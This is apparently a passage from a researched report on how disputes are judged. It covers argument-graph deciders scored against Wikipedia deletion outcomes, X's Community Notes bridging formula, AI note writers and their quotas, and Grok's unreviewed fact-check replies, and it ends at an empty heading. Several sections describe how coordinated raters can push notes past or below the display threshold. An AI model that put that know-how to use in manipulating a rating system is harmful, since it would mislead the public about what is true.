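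In one corrected case, the debate was about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport. The Decider first gave the "for" side a 38.5% chance of gaining more support. Two second-round arguments then questioned whether the other side's emotional anecdotes would win over undecided voters, which weakened two attacks and raised the chance to 52.6%. The "for" side did gain more support, so the revised prediction about the audience was right, but it isn't evidence about whether sport should allow the drugs.

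ArgLLM did worse than simple counting. It uses a model to generate arguments on both sides of each claim instead of starting from what the speakers said, which may make a one-sided discussion look balanced. Freedman and colleagues also found that an untrained graph scored 58.5% on one set of claims, while asking the same model directly scored 63.5%. Training the part that scores arguments raised the graph's result to 67.7%. Additional training also made the scores vary less when someone merely reworded an argument, a consistency that any fair judge of arguments needs.

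The graph helped most where the first verdict was close to even. Where the Decider was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. That difference could be chance, but the graph clearly didn't help there. The percentages that Han and colleagues report imply that this group had roughly 1,270 questions. On the other 900 or so, the graph corrected 39 more errors than it introduced, a gain of about 4 percentage points. It might be sensible to build a graph only when the first verdict is uncertain, although the system would then miss any correct minority view that the first verdict had confidently rejected.

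Results were less encouraging on factual claims, where the labels record whether a claim is true rather than who won. Han and colleagues tested a version of the same method that uses quadratic energy on three fact-checking datasets, each with two amounts of retrieved evidence. In all six settings it did worse than a decision model that read the evidence directly.

A different kind of graph did better on some of these tests. Where two pieces of evidence conflict, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. The system then gives a language model all the evidence, with a note of which items survived. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article attributed the hole to a tear caused by vomiting. The system rated the article's text more credible than its headline, and the language model correctly changed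 its answer from yes to no.

### What 97% on Wikipedia measures

The Wikipedia scores of about 97% measure how often models agree with closers, so they don't establish that models can already do a closer's job. The right answer to each question was whatever the closer had decided, so a model that avoided a closer's mistake would be marked wrong. Mayfield and Black describe these discussions as having "no objective right answer", since whether a subject deserves an article is often a judgment call. But a closer can still misread a discussion or misapply a policy, and the scores can't reveal either error.

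A model can also reach high agreement with closers without judging arguments. On Mayfield and Black's figures, following the majority and choosing "delete" in every tie would match the closer's decision about 93% of the time. On discussions without ties, a model could be wrong every time the closer overruled the majority and still score about 95%. Those are the cases that would test whether it can recognise a minority with the better argument.

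Many of the discussions are also short or lopsided. In the last ten years of Mayfield and Black's data, discussions averaged 4.3 votes each. Their best model was right on 97.3% of discussions that had five or fewer contributions and ended in deletion, but on only 85.3% of those that had more than ten and ended with the article being kept. A model will therefore score high on a sample with many easy deletions.

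Han and colleagues left the hardest outcome, "no consensus," out of their questions. They turned 250 discussions into 500 claims by pairing each true outcome with a wrong one, chosen at random from keep, delete, merge and redirect. Choosing the wrong outcomes at random also makes the task easier, because when a discussion is only about whether to keep or delete, the false claim will often be a merger that nobody suggested. The effect is modest, since a model that picked one outcome per discussion and judged both claims by it would still need to pick correctly in about 96.7% of discussions to score 97.8%.

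Prediction gets much harder when there are more outcomes to choose from. In *Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!*, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2025) asked models to pick among eight, including "no consensus" and "withdrawn". The best F1 score was 0.65, where 1 is perfect, and 0.57 when the researchers hid the editors' own "keep" and "delete" labels. One of the stronger models split its answers for no-consensus discussions almost evenly among "no consensus", "delete" and "keep". The models were smaller and older than those Han and colleagues used, and F1 isn't the same as accuracy, so the extra outcomes alone don't explain the gap between the two studies' results.

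On the 1,686 questions outside the Wikipedia set, the best graph method was right about 72.7% of the time, the Decider 70.8% and the language model 67.6%. The graph method's advantage over the Decider came entirely from these questions, since the two tied on the Wikipedia ones.

An earlier study that Mayfield and Black describe tried to measure the quality of deletion decisions by checking whether anyone later re-created the deleted articles or nominated the surviving ones for deletion again. Larger groups with a mix of experience made better decisions by this measure, and biased administrators made worse ones. A reversal is a reason to look at the case again, but it doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong, because new sources may have appeared since.

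## How Community Notes looks for agreement between opposed groups

Volunteers for Community Notes on X rate each proposed correction, and a formula determines from their ratings whether the public will see it. Nobody has the job of reading the arguments and explaining the outcome, as a Wikipedia closer is supposed to do. The formula rewards bridging, which is approval from people who usually disagree with one another, so a note can have the support of a large majority and still stay hidden.

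### From proposal to display

Contributors need at least six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and no record of breaking the site's rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). They start by rating other people's notes. A rating that matches a note's eventual status raises the contributor's Rating Impact score, and a mismatch lowers it. Only people who reach a minimum score may write notes.

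A contributor, or an AI note writer, then proposes a note on a post, usually a sentence or two with a link to a source. The note starts with the status Needs More Ratings, and the general public can't see it yet. Other contributors rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the formula treats as 1, 0.5 and 0. They choose which notes to rate.

X recalculates the scores every hour. According to X's documentation from March 2025, when a note passes, X waits at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note will soon lose its new status. The note then appears under the post for everyone. Its status can still change until X locks it, two weeks after the author wrote the note.

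### The scoring formula

The formula comes from software that predicts how much a viewer will like a film, based on that viewer's past ratings and everyone else's. For rater u and note n, it is

predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>

Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at X, explain each term in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. The general mean, μ, reflects how readily raters as a whole call notes helpful. The rater term, i<sub>u</sub>, is higher for people who like most notes. The viewpoint factors, f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub>, place the rater and the note on a line, and their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero. The note term, i<sub>n</sub>, is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it as the note's score.

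The model places raters along a line according to how they have rated notes in the past, without using any information about their politics. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) calls the people on either side of zero "camps". X uses only one dimension "to avoid overfitting" (mistaking chance patterns for real ones) and expects to add more as its data grow.

If one camp marks a note helpful and the other marks it not helpful, the model can fit those ratings by giving the note a viewpoint close to the first camp's, without raising the note term. As Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gaming Consensus*, a note that appeals only to one camp will therefore score low even if that camp is large and unanimous. The note term rises when people rate a note as more helpful than their rating habits and viewpoints would predict.

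The software fits the formula by choosing values that keep the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings small, with a penalty for large values. The penalty weight is 0.15 on the general mean, rater terms and note terms, but 0.03 on the viewpoint factors. The model therefore tends to attribute support to a shared viewpoint when either that or the note itself could explain it.

A note needs a note term of at least 0.40 to appear. Laprevotte (2026) adds in *Needs More Ratings* that the note's viewpoint factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and that its ratings must meet some minimum requirements. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note with a term of −0.08 or lower gets the status Not Helpful. Notes with terms between −0.08 and 0.40 stay at Needs More Ratings.

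The penalty also turns the threshold into a test of how much attention a note gets. Laprevotte calculates that it works like giving every note about nine imaginary ratings that contribute nothing. For a note with k real ratings,

note term = average excess × k / (k + 8.97)

where the average excess is how far the note's ratings exceed what the other three terms predict. With an average excess of 0.5, a note needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. With only ten ratings it would need an average excess of 0.76. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that failed the core model's tests only on the note term, and found that about a third would pass if they attracted enough further ratings of the same quality. Many never will. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no more ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

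X has built other parts around this core, including checks for groups of accounts that rate together. In November 2025 it added a second scoring model, the Gaussian scorer, which allows notes with fewer ratings to be displayed.

### Eighty raters against twenty

Bridging can reverse the result of a head count. In an invented example, one camp has 80 raters and the other has 20, and every rater marks each of two notes as helpful or not helpful.

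| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Large camp (80 raters) | 80% helpful | 55% helpful |
| Small camp (20 raters) | 10% helpful | 55% helpful |
| All 100 raters | 66% | 55% |
| Average with the camps weighted equally | 0.45 | 0.55 |

A wins on a head count because 64 people in the large camp and two in the small one like it. Weighting the camps equally puts B ahead, 0.55 to 0.45.

The formula can have the effect of weighting the camps equally, though nothing in it requires this. Suppose the large camp is at +1 on the viewpoint line and the small camp is at −1. If note A has a viewpoint of 0.35 and the other three terms add up to 0.45, the formula predicts 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80 for the large camp and 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10 for the small one, which matches their ratings exactly. Note B's ratings fit a viewpoint of 0, with the other terms adding up to 0.55. The general mean and the rater terms are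 the same for both notes, so B's note term must be 0.10 higher than A's.

This calculation leaves out the penalties and assumes that all the raters are equally generous and that the camps are equally far from zero. If the large camp were instead at +0.5 and the small one at −2, the same ratings would give note A a viewpoint of 0.28 and a base of 0.66, which equals its share of the head count, and A would win. So how well the formula protects a small camp depends on where the fitted model puts zero. X's real camps have also been less lopsided than 80 to 20. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the split was about 58 to 42 before October 2022.

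B's 0.55 can't be compared with the 0.40 threshold either, because the note term is only part of the 0.55. In practice, B would almost certainly stay hidden, since 45% of each camp dislikes it. Among the notes X displayed in Laprevotte's data, the median share of "not helpful" ratings was 6.7%.

### A minority camp and a minority opinion

Bridging protects a small camp from a large one, but it doesn't necessarily protect a minority that is right. Suppose one rater in ten knows that tomatoes can be above pH 4.6, and these raters are spread evenly across both camps. A note about acidity would lose by nine to one in each camp, so weighting the camps equally wouldn't help it.

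The camps may also have little to do with the division that matters in a dispute. A technical expert consulted by Meta's Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, gave the example of a country whose contributors rate notes according to whether the post supports a particular football star. The model would learn that division, even if the country's main political conflict were about something else. The Board warns in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that prejudice against a minority could become the "bridge" between larger groups that otherwise disagree. A false note about that minority could then pass because both groups like it.

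Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which depends partly on whether it is true, but also on its style and whether the post needs a note. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (Xing, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) counted the reasons raters gave. The most common reasons for calling a note helpful were that it was clear, gave important context and addressed the post's claim. Common reasons for calling a note unhelpful included that it missed key points and that it wasn't needed, and a rater can choose the second of these without disputing any fact in the note.

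A correct note can also fail because one camp rejects it. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. The Associated Press's automated feed had loaded the votes for one group of candidates sixty seconds before those for the group that included Pratt. He gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. The county's public records showed this, and a federal prosecutor from the Trump administration called the claim false after reviewing them.

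DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts making the claim, which together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, but none of the 60 appeared. Most had plenty of ratings, and an outside tool that distinguishes notes with too few ratings from notes whose raters disagree classed nearly all of them as "No Consensus". DiResta concludes that a party that wants to believe a rumour can veto a basic fact check. This is an inference, because the essay doesn't break the ratings down by camp, but it seems the best explanation for so many well-sourced notes failing to appear.

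The same requirement keeps false notes out. Eight of the 60 notes argued that the rumour was true, and they didn't appear either. In October 2025 someone proposed a note claiming that MSNBC's footage of a protest in Boston was from 2017. The footage was new, and X never approved the note. CJR (2025) reports that screenshots of it spread anyway and that Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them.

### How many notes stay hidden

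In 2025, roughly 90% of notes on X never appeared, according to the news site Indicator. The share that did appear fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, but has since recovered a little. According to Laprevotte's data, X displayed 91,670 of the 857,256 notes that people and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026, or 10.7%.

Many hidden notes deserve to be hidden, so these figures don't measure how often the system fails. A better test is to check whether X displays the accurate notes written for misleading posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did this before the 2024 US election. According to Arab News' *Report says crowd-sourced fact checks on X fail to address flood* (2024), the group found that X did not display the accurate notes on 209 of 283 misleading posts about the election (74%).

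NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, looked at posts spreading false claims about the US midterm elections of November 2026. Only 13 carried a note, and NewsGuard put the share without one at 93.1%, which implies a sample of just under 190 posts. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), Elon Musk, X's owner, had promoted at least four of the false claims, none of which carried a note. The percentage includes both posts on which raters deadlocked and posts for which nobody wrote a note, so bridging may not explain all the missing notes.

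The finding still gives an AI reason to treat a missing note as almost no evidence that a post is true. If 93.1% of false election posts have no note, a missing note would multiply the odds that a post is true by only 1/0.931, or about 1.07, even if true posts never got notes.

A displayed note is much better evidence, at least on some subjects. Laprevotte cites a 2024 study in which medical professionals judged 98% of the notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme in several languages, summarises the early research more cautiously, saying that displayed notes tend to be accurate "at least in some domains". Notes on breaking political news often lack the large body of published research that vaccine notes can rely on.

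### Ratings that aren't independent

Agreement between camps is good evidence only if the camps judge independently of each other. People can weaken that independence by coordinating their ratings, and the programme's rewards may weaken it too.

Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, tested the core formula on data up to January 2025. Of the notes that had at least ten ratings and scored below the median, up to 10.7% could have crossed the display threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings from accounts that appeared to hold different views. The test left out X's other defences, and X has since added protections against this kind of false consensus.

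Coordinated raters can also try to hide a note. In simulations cited by both Laprevotte and the Oversight Board, 5% to 20% of raters could suppress targeted helpful notes. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) describes a real attempt. A note correcting a post about Jacqueline Kennedy reached helpful status about three hours after its author proposed it. The person behind the post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note not helpful, and about a day later it had lost that status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked, because notes also lose helpful status through ordinary rating. Researchers found at least twenty other appeals of this kind from that channel and another.

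Rating Impact, which X introduced in September 2022, gives honest contributors a reason to go along with the majority too. Someone who expects a note to fail can protect their score by voting against it, whatever they think of it. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after 1 October 2022 and found that the share of raters on the smaller side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between how much raters agreed with a note's viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

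Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as conformity. If they are right, some apparent agreement between the camps is the majority's opinion counted twice. But the link between viewpoint and rating would also weaken if people had become fairer. The programme was growing quickly at the time too, though the researchers found that established raters moved more than newcomers, so new arrivals can't account for the whole shift. Instead of rewarding raters who match the outcome, they propose giving more weight to those whose judgments are consistent, after allowing for their usual generosity and viewpoint, so that consistent dissenters would keep their influence.

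### Silence as the price of trust

Defenders of the system reply that it has to leave many posts without notes if people on both sides are to trust the notes that do appear. Li and colleagues argue that trust in Community Notes depends on who evaluates the notes, not on who writes them. If X overruled the raters whenever it was sure of the facts, many people would dismiss the notes as another ruling from an authority.

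De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, take this argument seriously but criticize the results. They found that people across the political spectrum appear to trust the notes. They also found that roughly half of the notes were on "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle, while accurate notes on politically charged events often stayed hidden. They suggest that these findings are connected, and that displaying notes more often could erode trust.

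That is plausible, but nobody has tested it by displaying more notes and measuring the effect on trust. Withholding notes also does harm, since studies that Laprevotte cites found that notes cut the resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. Showing a note late can be nearly as harmful as not showing it at all. De la Fuente and colleagues found a median gap of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its note, by which time most people who will see the post have seen it.

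Laprevotte proposes a rule that could let X display more notes without giving up on bridging. It would display a note if its ratings were at least as strong as those of five notes X had already displayed, on eight measures that include the support and opposition from each camp. The note would also have to qualify after one extra hostile rating. When replayed on X's data, the rule added 35,945 notes. These were slightly less popular than X's usual notes among contributors who were shown notes at random. Of these contributors' ratings, 85.8% were "helpful" for the added notes, compared with 86.5% for the notes that only X's system displayed and 90.8% for all the notes X displayed.

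The replay couldn't measure trust, and Laprevotte acknowledges that the rule would make it easier for coordinated accounts to promote a note. The rule would also do little to help the Los Angeles notes if one camp was determined to reject them. In that case, X would have to decide that some facts don't need both camps' approval, and somebody would have to judge which ones.

### Meta's version

Meta built its own Community Notes from X's published code after ending its professional fact-checking in the United States in 2025. A note must include a link and win approval from contributors who usually disagree. Meta doesn't reduce the reach of posts that receive a note. In September 2025, the company said it displayed about 6% of notes, an even lower share than on X.

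The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote under the new system. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes that Facebook, Instagram and Threads displayed in the month before the vote. A language model classified about a quarter as being about US politics, and Mantzarlis agreed with its labels in 90% of the cases he checked. Some notes corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to flag. Many others gave opinions or unneeded context instead of checking facts, as one might expect when raters only have to find a note helpful.

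Outsiders can't tell how many correct political notes went undisplayed, because Meta publishes only some of the notes it displays and none of those it doesn't display. Mantzarlis's count also can't be compared with NewsGuard's figure for X, because NewsGuard started from false posts rather than displayed notes.

In March 2026 the Oversight Board advised Meta on expanding the programme to other countries, but did not evaluate how well it works in the United States. The Board accepted that a low display rate may reflect a deliberate choice to put quality and legitimacy ahead of volume, but it seriously doubted that so few notes, arriving so late, could deal with harmful misinformation. It advised Meta to leave out, at least at first, countries in crisis or prolonged conflict and countries with a history of coordinated disinformation. It also called for extreme caution where violent political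 divisions don't fall along a single line, because the formula may miss the division that matters most.

Meta says in its *Community Notes PAO*, last updated in June 2026, that it is implementing the Board's first recommendation "in part" and will report on the criteria it uses. In September, Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards replacing its fact-checking programme there.

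## AI-written notes and AI verdicts on X

AI now takes part in disputes on X in two ways. AI programs write Community Notes, and human raters decide whether the public sees them. The rating process takes hours, and most notes stay hidden. Users can also reply to a post with "@grok is this true?", and Grok posts a verdict about a minute later. Nobody reviews the verdict before it is posted, so readers see any mistakes it contains.

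### How an AI earns the right to write notes

X admitted its first AI note writer in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Its authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok. An applicant first writes practice notes that raters never see, and X runs automatic checks on the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. A model trained on past ratings also scores whether each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the practice notes must score above the 20th percentile of displayed notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. None of the checks tests whether a note is true, so the raters have to judge that. Of 65 accounts that started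 this process, 32 went on to publish notes.

Once admitted, an AI gets a daily limit that depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (displayed − rejected) / (displayed + rejected + undecided)

The main calculation covers the last 14 days and skips undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so an AI doesn't lose quota just because few people saw its notes.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
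| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

This standard is demanding. Among human notes that had at least ten ratings or a decision, raters approved 10.4% and rejected 9.0%, so the hit rate, which is the difference between the two, was 1.4%. An AI that did no better could publish about five notes a day.

The quota rewards an AI for predicting what raters will approve, which isn't always what is true. Suppose an AI writes 100 notes on scams and fake images, and raters approve 25 and reject none. Its hit rate is 25%, so it may write 500 notes a day. It then writes 100 accurate notes on election rumours, which get plenty of ratings, but raters are too divided to approve or reject any of them. The hit rate falls to 12.5% and the limit to 125 a day. In this example, an AI that avoids disputes in which one camp rejects the facts can write four times as many notes, although X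 doesn't tell AI writers to avoid them.

X's own AI, the Community Writer, works under the same limits and makes these predictions at every stage. It first estimates which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note. In the largest set of posts that X offers to AI writers, this step skipped about a quarter of the posts where a human note succeeded. Two versions of Grok then draft notes, one of them trained on what raters have found helpful. Several filters then check each draft. One predicts whether raters will approve it, and another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. A third examines screenshots of the post and the cited pages, for example to check that a supposedly old video appears in the older source. In June 2026, the Community Writer drafted notes on 76,787 posts from that largest set, submitted notes on 8,981 of them and had a note displayed on 946.

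It also deletes its own notes if they seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time. The deletion model uses data on how raters with different viewpoints voted, so it can account for early ratings that come mostly from one side. But a correct note deleted after poor early ratings has no chance to recover.

### Who writes the notes now

Indicator found that AI wrote about 11% of displayed notes in December 2025 and 18% in early January. It also found that by early May, eight AI accounts were writing 50.3% of displayed notes. In June, the Community Writer alone wrote 52%, and 59% of the posts with a displayed note had one by an AI.

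Indicator's May article described the people behind the bots as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. Raters still decide which notes appear, but they can only choose from those proposed, and one company's model now supplies 41% of them.

Miller and colleagues argue that AI adds to human work instead of replacing it. X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. Of the posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal. The researchers infer from the missing human proposals that contributors were satisfied with the AI's note. But some of those contributors might have written a good note themselves if the AI hadn't proposed one first. The Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts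 where someone else also proposed a note.

### AI notes compared with human notes

The think tank R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, of which AI wrote 31,464. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that raters either approved or rejected, they approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones.

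These percentages exaggerate the AI writers' lead. AI writers can only submit notes that call a post misleading, while 17.6% of the human notes called a post accurate, and X never displays those. Without them, the human display rate rises to about 10.9%. Such notes lower the human success rate too, because raters can get them rejected but not displayed. The two groups also write about different posts, since X offers AI writers posts that users have already questioned, whereas people can write about any post.

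The same problem affects R Street's main criticism of AI notes, that many are unnecessary. Raters gave this reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings of AI notes and 42.4% of those for human notes. But X's form doesn't offer that reason for notes that confirm a post, which pulls the human figure down. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found the reason in 53% to 57% of "not helpful" ratings given since 2023 to notes that call a post misleading, so the AI figure looks ordinary.

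For a closer comparison, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and, if so, wrote it. They compared the AI writer's 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

Human notes had a higher raw display rate than AI notes (18.0% against 13.1%), but the AI had to wait until enough users had flagged a post before it could write a note. On posts with both kinds of note, the human note came first about two thirds of the time. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22. X's scoring formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, so the AI notes would have scored lower even if they had been just as good.

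Li and Bakker tried to remove this disadvantage in two ways. In the main analysis, they compared individual ratings on X's scale of 0 to 1. AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. This is still a good result for a system that needs approval from both camps, since AI notes gained approval on one side without losing it on the other. But the preference for AI notes did not hold across the whole political spectrum, since the fitted curve puts them below human notes among the raters furthest to the right.

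They also recalculated X's scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. With so few ratings per note, hardly any of either kind would have reached the display threshold, and the difference in display rates (2.4% against 1.9%) could be chance. When someone had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 54% of the remaining cases.

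The reasons raters gave suggest that AI notes did better on sourcing and tone than on accuracy. Raters praised the sources in AI notes more often than those in human notes, and less often called the AI notes biased or speculative. But when raters disliked a note, they called it incorrect about as often whether an AI (24.0%) or a person (22.6%) had written it. The AI also tended to correct jokes and satire as if they were factual claims. Other AI writers may have different strengths, and *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers and Their Contributions on Community Notes* (Gong and Wu, 2026) describes the whole group.

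### Accurate notes that raters didn't pass

DiResta built her AI writer to answer rumours about the 2026 midterms, and she approves each note before submitting it. Finding evidence was harder than she expected. State and local government sites often block bots, and an election official may explain an incident on a social platform that the AI writer can't read. The AI writer then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere.

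The bot depends on the raters even when its evidence is good. It has addressed rumours such as the false claim that the candidate James Talarico had been hospitalised in a mental institution. DiResta warns that on intensely partisan subjects, even well-supported corrections often don't appear.

When a rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes in Los Angeles, AI programs wrote 13 of the accurate notes that DiResta found, but raters approved none of them. X's Collaborative Note tool drafts notes that experienced contributors can help edit. On the original viral post, it at first confirmed that the screenshot was real but missed that Pratt's votes had arrived a minute later. Early on, Grok called the result anomalous, with the caveat that the data might be incomplete. It gave accurate answers only after corrections had appeared online.

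Some contributors then proposed notes saying that Grok had confirmed the rumour. Raters marked these unhelpful, so in this dispute they blocked a mistaken AI verdict as well as the truth. Raters have also stopped mistakes by AI note writers. CJR reports that an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote the false note about MSNBC's footage of the Boston protest.

### Asking Grok instead

People ask Grok for much more than fact checks. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025. Users wanted to verify something in 17.8% of them, and another 12.5% concerned debates, including requests such as "Who is right?" Most answers reached only small audiences.

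Wack and Warren focused on requests for verification. They took a random tenth of the replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true", a sample of 47,899 queries. After removing deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, they had 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. They used Anthropic's Claude to sort Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined, and matched the posts to the public Community Notes data.

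Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts and rated 51.4% of them true. Counting each query separately lowers the share to 46.9%, because posts rated false attracted more questions. Either way, people who doubted a post were about as likely to be questioning one Grok rated true as one it rated false.

The table compares what the two systems provided on the questioned posts, except that the figures for links in notes come from R Street.

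| | Community Notes | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned posts covered | 3.3% had a displayed note | at least 83% had an answer |
| Median wait after a question | 7.3 hours | 59 seconds |
| Who must approve the answer | raters who usually disagree | nobody |
| Link or named source | 100% of AI notes and 88% of human notes had a link | 30.4% of answers had a link or named source |
| Can confirm that a post is true | no | yes |

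Contributors had written a note on only 15.6% of the posts, so the gap in coverage arose mostly because nobody proposed one. Even when a note eventually appeared, it was visible before the first question to Grok in only 5.7% of cases, so most people who asked Grok had no note to read.

### How often Grok is right

The 51.4% figure is based on Grok's verdicts, which may be wrong. To check them, Wack and Warren had another AI system, Perplexity, judge a sample of the posts without seeing Grok's answers. Where Perplexity could resolve the claim, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Two AI systems that search the same web may share mistakes, so Grok's accuracy could be lower than these rates suggest.

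According to Wack and Warren, Renault and colleagues compared Grok with three professional fact-checkers, who rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok-3, an older version, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

Grok's agreement rate with the fact-checkers was 57.9%, but it may have been right on some of the other 42% of posts, because fact-checkers make mistakes too. Suppose each fact-checker picks the right label 75% of the time, errs independently and divides the errors evenly between the two wrong labels. Two of them would agree about 59% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²/2). Grok would match one of them 57.9% of the time if it were right on about 73% of posts. Real fact-checkers probably share some errors, which would lower these accuracy figures.

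On this reading, Grok-3 was nearly as good as a single professional fact-checker, but a panel is more reliable. Under the same assumptions, at least two of the three fact-checkers would be right 84% of the time. Fact-checkers can also ask a colleague to review a hard case before publishing, whereas Grok publishes at once.

Readers often can't check Grok's answers. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no support. X's Community Writer also uses Grok models, yet X requires nearly all of an applicant's practice notes to have working links. Grok's poor sourcing therefore seems to be due more to X's requirements than to the model's limits.

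### Why X never displays a note that confirms a post

Community Notes contributors can classify a post as "not misleading". They wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts that people had questioned, or 27.3% of all notes on those posts. X showed none of them to the public, though other raters can see them. Wack and Warren found the reason in the programme's published code, which lets a note reach Helpful status only if it calls the post misleading. X's documentation states the same rule.

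X stopped assigning statuses to confirming notes in March 2022, after raters often said the post didn't need a note. It later resumed rejecting them but has not restored the Helpful status, although it plans to, according to its documentation.

Under this rule, contributors can do little to defend a true post that a crowd wrongly calls fake. They can vote down a note that disputes the post, but they can't show a correction to the people who doubt it. Readers also can't distinguish a post that contributors have checked and found accurate from one that nobody has checked.

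Wack and Warren suggest displaying confirming notes, as a test, when they meet the same standards as other notes. On the questioned posts, 60.6% of ratings on confirming notes were "helpful", compared with 50.0% of those on notes that called a post misleading. But their more detailed figures are a reason for caution.

| "Helpful" share of ratings | Grok judged the post true | Grok judged the post false |
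|---|---|---|
| Notes calling the post misleading | 47.8% | 54.7% |
| Notes confirming the post | 58.6% | 62.2% |

When Grok judged a post false, raters gave more favorable ratings both to notes calling the post misleading and to notes confirming it. Unless Grok was often wrong, raw approval would be a poor way to choose which confirming notes to display. Bridging might do better, since the people who approve a false confirmation may come mostly from one camp, but these figures can't establish that. A confirming note could also seem to endorse a post that states a true fact in a misleading way.

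### Weighing speed against review

Grok gave a clear verdict on 78% of the posts it answered. If 80% of those verdicts were right, every 1,000 answered posts would produce about 620 correct verdicts and 160 wrong ones. Community Notes displayed a note on about 33 of every 1,000 questioned posts. At that accuracy, Grok would help far more often than Community Notes, but it would also give nearly five times as many wrong verdicts as Community Notes displayed notes.

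An error in a displayed note does more damage than one in a Grok reply, because the note appears under the post for everyone, while the reply mostly informs the person who asked. But notes lose much of this reach because they typically appear after about 80% of a post's engagement, according to studies cited by Laprevotte.

Grok and Community Notes usually agreed when they judged the same post. Grok gave a clear verdict on about 800 posts with a displayed note, calling about 650 of them false and the other 152 true. Of the notes on those 152 posts, 37% objected only to the framing, missing context, outdated information or a side detail, so they didn't really conflict with Grok's verdict. Another 57% called the central claim false, so either Grok or the raters had made a mistake. Wack and Warren didn't determine which.

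Agreement between Grok and a note is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Community Writer uses Grok models, so a note and a Grok reply may come from closely related systems that searched the same sources. Human contributors sometimes rely on Grok too, and Li and Bakker found that 2.6% of human notes cited it. The raters' approval adds some independent judgment, unless they asked Grok before voting.

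X could hold Grok's verdicts to a higher standard without making them much slower. Each verdict could link to its evidence, as a note does, so that readers could catch some mistakes themselves. When a claim is only hours old, Grok could also report that it has found no account from anyone in a position to know. In Los Angeles, that answer would have been a better first response than calling the vote count anomalous.

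## Minority views in AI summaries of disputes

Whoever summarizes a long thread has to decide which arguments to include, which to put first, how much space to give each, and whether to write "most agree" or "members are divided". Those choices affect how people who never open the thread judge the dispute. Readers can see that Grok has taken a side when it calls a post false, but a summary looks more like a neutral report.

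### Two summaries of one thread

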